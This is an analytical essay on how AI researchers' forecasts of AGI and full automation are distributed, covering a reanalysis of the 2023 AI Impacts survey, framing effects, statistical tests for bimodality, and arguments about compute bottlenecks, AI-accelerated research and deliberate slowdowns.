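The largest body of evidence on how opinion is distributed is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. For each milestone, half of them gave the probability of reaching it within each of three set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Analysts, not the respondents, then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and combined the curves.

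The original analysis used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable numbers and so can match two answers exactly but usually not three. The analysts chose the curve with the smallest squared error in the probabilities, which penalizes a five-point gap near 99% no more than one near 50%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski instead used flexible curves that pass through all three answers. This barely changed the combined result, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

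As with LEAP's fitted curves, neither kind can show whether a respondent's own forecast has two peaks. Someone who expects AGI around either 2030 or 2060, but thinks a date in between is unlikely, could give the same three answers as someone whose forecast has one broad peak, and both would get the same curve. The survey is therefore evidence about how researchers differ from each other, but not about divided opinions within one person.

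The choice of rule for combining the curves matters more than the choice of curve. Better curve fitting can't fix the problem that probabilities of 0 and 1 cause for the geometric mean of odds, because many respondents entered 0% or 100% themselves. If a group contains both, the formula is undefined. Computer arithmetic also adds a bias, because a computer can store a probability of one in a billion billion but rounds a probability that close to 1 up to exactly 1. As a result, a forecaster who is extremely confident in an early date is treated as certain, but one who is equally confident in a late date is not.

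That left the mean and the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski also merged the question about automating every task with the one about automating every occupation.

| Answers and rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The original paper gave 2116 for occupations, slightly later than this recalculation. Adamczewski merged the questions because readers tend to remember only one number and can pick the one they like. Of seven articles that cited either date, six gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks.

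The merged forecast is much narrower than either of its parts. Its dates for a 20% and an 80% chance are 55 years apart, compared with 79 years for the tasks forecast and almost 800 for the occupations forecast. Merging two sets of answers that disagree by decades should have widened the forecast, but switching from the mean to the median narrowed it by more, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are.

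Adamczewski recommends also showing the middle half of the individual curves. In that range, the chance of full automation is between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. So a quarter of researchers thought full automation by 2048 almost impossible, and another quarter thought it more likely than not.

### Do researchers form two camps?

The most direct evidence of two camps comes from the question about occupations. Adamczewski plotted the probability on each person's curve for particular years. For 2040 and 2060, most of the probabilities were very low, with a tail of higher ones. For 2080 and 2100, they formed two big clusters, one near 0 and one near 1, and Adamczewski calls opinion "extremely polarised". The answers about tasks were never strongly split this way.

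Forecasters' probabilities can form two clusters even when their dates form only one. Suppose their central dates for an AI milestone follow a bell curve around 2080 with a standard deviation of 30 years, and each forecaster's own standard deviation is ten years. A forecaster with a central date of 2060 would give a 98% chance of reaching the milestone by 2080, while one with a central date of 2100 would give 2%. About a third of the group would give less than 10%, and another third more than 90%. A histogram of their probabilities would therefore have peaks near 0% and 100%, even though the most common central date is 2080.

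With bell curves like these, the probabilities for the middle year cluster near 0% and 100% whenever the central dates vary more than each forecaster's own distribution does. If the two spreads are equal, the probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and if the dates vary less, most are near 50%. The clusters are therefore good evidence that researchers' dates for occupations differ by more than each researcher's own uncertainty, but weak evidence of early and late camps with few people in between.

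The dates don't show whether forecasts have one peak or two. Among people asked when the chance would reach 50%, the middle 70% of answers ran from 20 to 200 years for occupations, with a median of 70, and from 7 to 50 years for tasks, with a median of 20. Both ranges are roughly symmetrical around the median on a logarithmic scale, as a single wide cluster would be, but two overlapping clusters could produce the same figures.

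Some of the clustering may also come from the fitted curves. The half of respondents who gave probabilities for set periods did not have to consider occupations beyond 2073. At least 15% of them put the chance by that year at zero, so their answers don't indicate when full automation might happen, and any date in their curves comes from the fitting procedure. Since 85% of this half gave a probability of 60% or less for 2073, few gave one near 1. In the other half, who named dates, at least 15% expected the chance to reach 90% by 2058. The cluster near 1 for 2080 therefore probably contains many more people from the half who named dates. Plotting the two halves separately would show how much of the apparent split comes from the form of the question.

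Adamczewski published the reanalysis in December 2024, the same month AI Impacts surveyed researchers again. According to Portfolio.hu, the median date for occupations moved from 2116 to 2098 in the new survey. The gap between the dates for occupations and tasks shrank from 69 years to 56, and the organisers still could not fully explain it. We can't tell from these dates whether the clusters near 0 and 1 have shrunk too, because a median can move earlier while opinion stays just as divided. The survey also predates all the progress of 2025 and 2026.

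Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a much smaller but more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible. The share expecting AGI falls from roughly 12% of respondents per year in the first two years to 6% per year in the next three, which looks like one early peak. The remaining 30% or so could include a second cluster of much later dates.

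The Cybernews poll weakens a common explanation for the two supposed camps, which is that people who think current methods are enough expect AGI soon, while people who think AGI needs a breakthrough expect it decades from now. Of the researchers polled, 52% said that a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, but 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. These shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have held both views. Presumably some of them think the breakthrough has happened or is close.

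### Framing, round numbers and a formal test

The way a question is asked can shift answers by decades. When asked about tasks, the median person who named a date for a 50% chance chose 2043, 20 years away. The median person who gave probabilities reached 50% only for the 40-year period, ending in 2063. The difference was just as clear for shop assistants. About 85% of those who named a date expected a 50% chance of automating the job by 2043 or earlier, but among those who gave probabilities, the median for 2043 was only 50%.

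Pooling the two halves could therefore create two peaks without any real disagreement. If everyone held the same view but the form of the question shifted their answers by 20 years, the pool would have two peaks as long as the standard deviation within each half was below ten years. The real answers vary so much that a shift of this size only widens the single peak.

Pooling can also hide a split between two groups of forecasts. The medians for tasks and occupations are 20 and 70 years away, but on a logarithmic scale the two groups of answers are only about 1.2 standard deviations apart. That is well below the two standard deviations usually needed for separate peaks, so merging the groups, as Adamczewski did, would usually produce a single peak and hide the 50-year difference.

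The difference between tasks and occupations is partly a framing effect. Both survey questions told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, although Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to the time the economy needs to adopt machines. But only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, and the question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion on this subject is unstable rather than divided, in which case the same person might belong to the early camp on one form of the question and the late camp on another.

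Round numbers cause smaller distortions. People asked for a number of years tend to give round ones such as 20, 50 or 100, so a histogram of their dates can have spikes at 2043, 2073 and 2123 that have nothing to do with AI. Probabilities also cluster at round values. For example, more than a quarter of those asked about shop assistants gave a 100% chance by 2073.

Adamczewski identified the clusters from histograms, without a formal test. A common test is the dip test, which J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985. If a distribution has a single peak, its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the curve of this shape that comes closest to the data's cumulative curve and measures the largest vertical gap between them. It then compares that gap with the gaps that arise by chance in samples from a flat distribution. A large gap is evidence of more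 than one peak.

The test could easily give misleading results on this survey. It might well confirm two clusters in the probabilities for 2080, but a single group of confident people could produce both. It might detect only a preference for round numbers in the dates, because with hundreds of answers even small spikes become statistically significant. A fair test would use each person's central date, analyze the two forms of the question separately and allow for rounding. Until someone runs such a test, the survey supports wide disagreement among researchers but not two separate camps.

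### This decade or much later

AGI could still be most likely to arrive in one of two separate periods, even if forecasters don't form two camps. In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Todd argues something similar. He says AI has improved because companies have increased investment and their research workforce exponentially, and that at current rates they will hit bottlenecks around 2030. Either this growth produces AGI by about then, or progress slows significantly. If it slows, AI might remain a tool, though a much better one, and never learn to handle long, poorly defined work that is hard to check.

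*Slowdown After 2028* explains why the alternative could be so late. Companies can't keep increasing their spending at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Natural text for training will run out around the same time. Repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050. The revenue growth of 2025 and 2026 makes that commercial success more likely, but the next stage of compute growth would cost far more.

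These arguments support an early peak, but not a second one. Suppose each doubling of training compute is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI. After 2030, it would take about twenty years to get as many doublings as in this decade, so the chance of AGI per year would drop by half around 2030 and stay low. The forecast would have an early peak and a long tail.

A single-peaked forecast of this kind can still have a misleading median. Suppose that, if AGI hasn't arrived yet, it has a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030 and a 2% chance in each later year. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is then 34%. The median is 2044, although the chance of AGI arriving in that year is only about 1%. A planner who prepared for 2044 would make much the same mistake as one who prepared for the average of 2030 and 2050.

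The people who make this argument seem to have such a curve in mind. Todd drew an illustrative distribution for AGI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reproduced it as a fair picture of his uncertainty. Patel's median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person was 2032. Ord includes the curve in the Forethought essay among others with one early peak and a long tail.

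A forecast should have a second peak only if there is a reason why AGI would become more likely again at a particular later time. For example, current methods might fail and their replacement might take about 20 years to develop. But few people could say whether it would take 10 years or 40, and the wider that range is, the flatter the second peak becomes.

Some people also doubt that progress would slow so much. In the discussion of *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, one commenter objected to the suggestion that nothing substantially new might appear until 2040 or 2050, because that would be the longest gap between major inventions since the aeroplane. The reply was that more than 90% of progress in algorithms depends on growing computing power, so slower growth in computing would slow new ideas too. If the commenter is right, AGI remains fairly likely throughout the 2030s, and the low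 stretch between the early and late dates largely disappears. A slowdown in new ideas would make the early peak stand out more sharply from the tail.

### If progress speeds itself up

A feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, could produce a sharper division. With a strong loop, AGI might arrive within a year or two. Without one, the bottlenecks might come first. After METR's November report, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its past rate. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Lifland moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, in a statement quoted by Zvi.

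Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who found that the report "is missing too much". METR's own estimate was also wide. METR would not have been surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, which would cut five years of work to between 20 months and almost four years. That range is continuous, with no obvious gap in the middle.

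Uncertainty about the loop's strength doesn't have to produce two peaks either, although small differences in strength lead to very different dates. Suppose AI's abilities must double ten more times and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, all ten take four and a half years. If every doubling takes a year, they take ten years, and if each takes 20% longer than the one before, they take 26.

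Now suppose someone's uncertainty about that ratio is a bell curve centred on no change, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their most likely date for the tenth doubling is a little over four years away, their median is ten years away, and they have a one in six chance of waiting more than 26 years. This forecast again has one early peak and a long tail. It would have two peaks only if they thought the loop was either clearly strong or clearly weak, and unlikely to be near the balance point.

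A forecast will have two peaks if the forecaster treats the dispute as a choice between an explosion and a plateau, and one peak if they treat it as a question of degree. METR's range fits the second approach better.

### A deliberate slowdown

The date could also be late if governments or companies deliberately slow AI down. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Amodei called for slower AI development on September 12, 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was not enough and argued that companies could stop without waiting for each other.

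The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* shows what a long slowdown might look like. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

Unlike a gradual loss of momentum, a delay of known length would copy the early peak to a later date. Suppose the forecast without a slowdown is a bell curve around 2030 with a standard deviation of three years, and there is an even chance of a delay of exactly ten years. The combined forecast then has peaks near 2030 and 2040, and is half as high midway between them. With a standard deviation of five years or more, the two peaks would merge.

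The late peak could easily disappear, because nobody knows how long a slowdown would last. If the delay averages ten years with a standard deviation of five, the late peak in this example shrinks to an almost flat shoulder. A treaty with a fixed end date would make the late peak sharper, while a series of short pauses would mostly widen the early one. A slowdown is more likely if AI seems about to advance very fast, so it would mainly shift probability away from the earliest dates.

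Published individual forecasts give little support for two peaks, but they can't rule out a late peak of this kind. Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 has one early peak and a long tail, and the August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues have early medians and long tails. But the August forecasts and the project's November estimate leave out a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Anyone planning with such a forecast has to account for the chance of a slowdown. A planner who accepts the November estimate of a 35–65% chance that AI surpasses top experts before 2028, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule this out, should lower the estimate to about 25–46%. The removed probability moves to 2028 or later, and how tightly it clusters there depends on how long the planner expects the slowdown to last.
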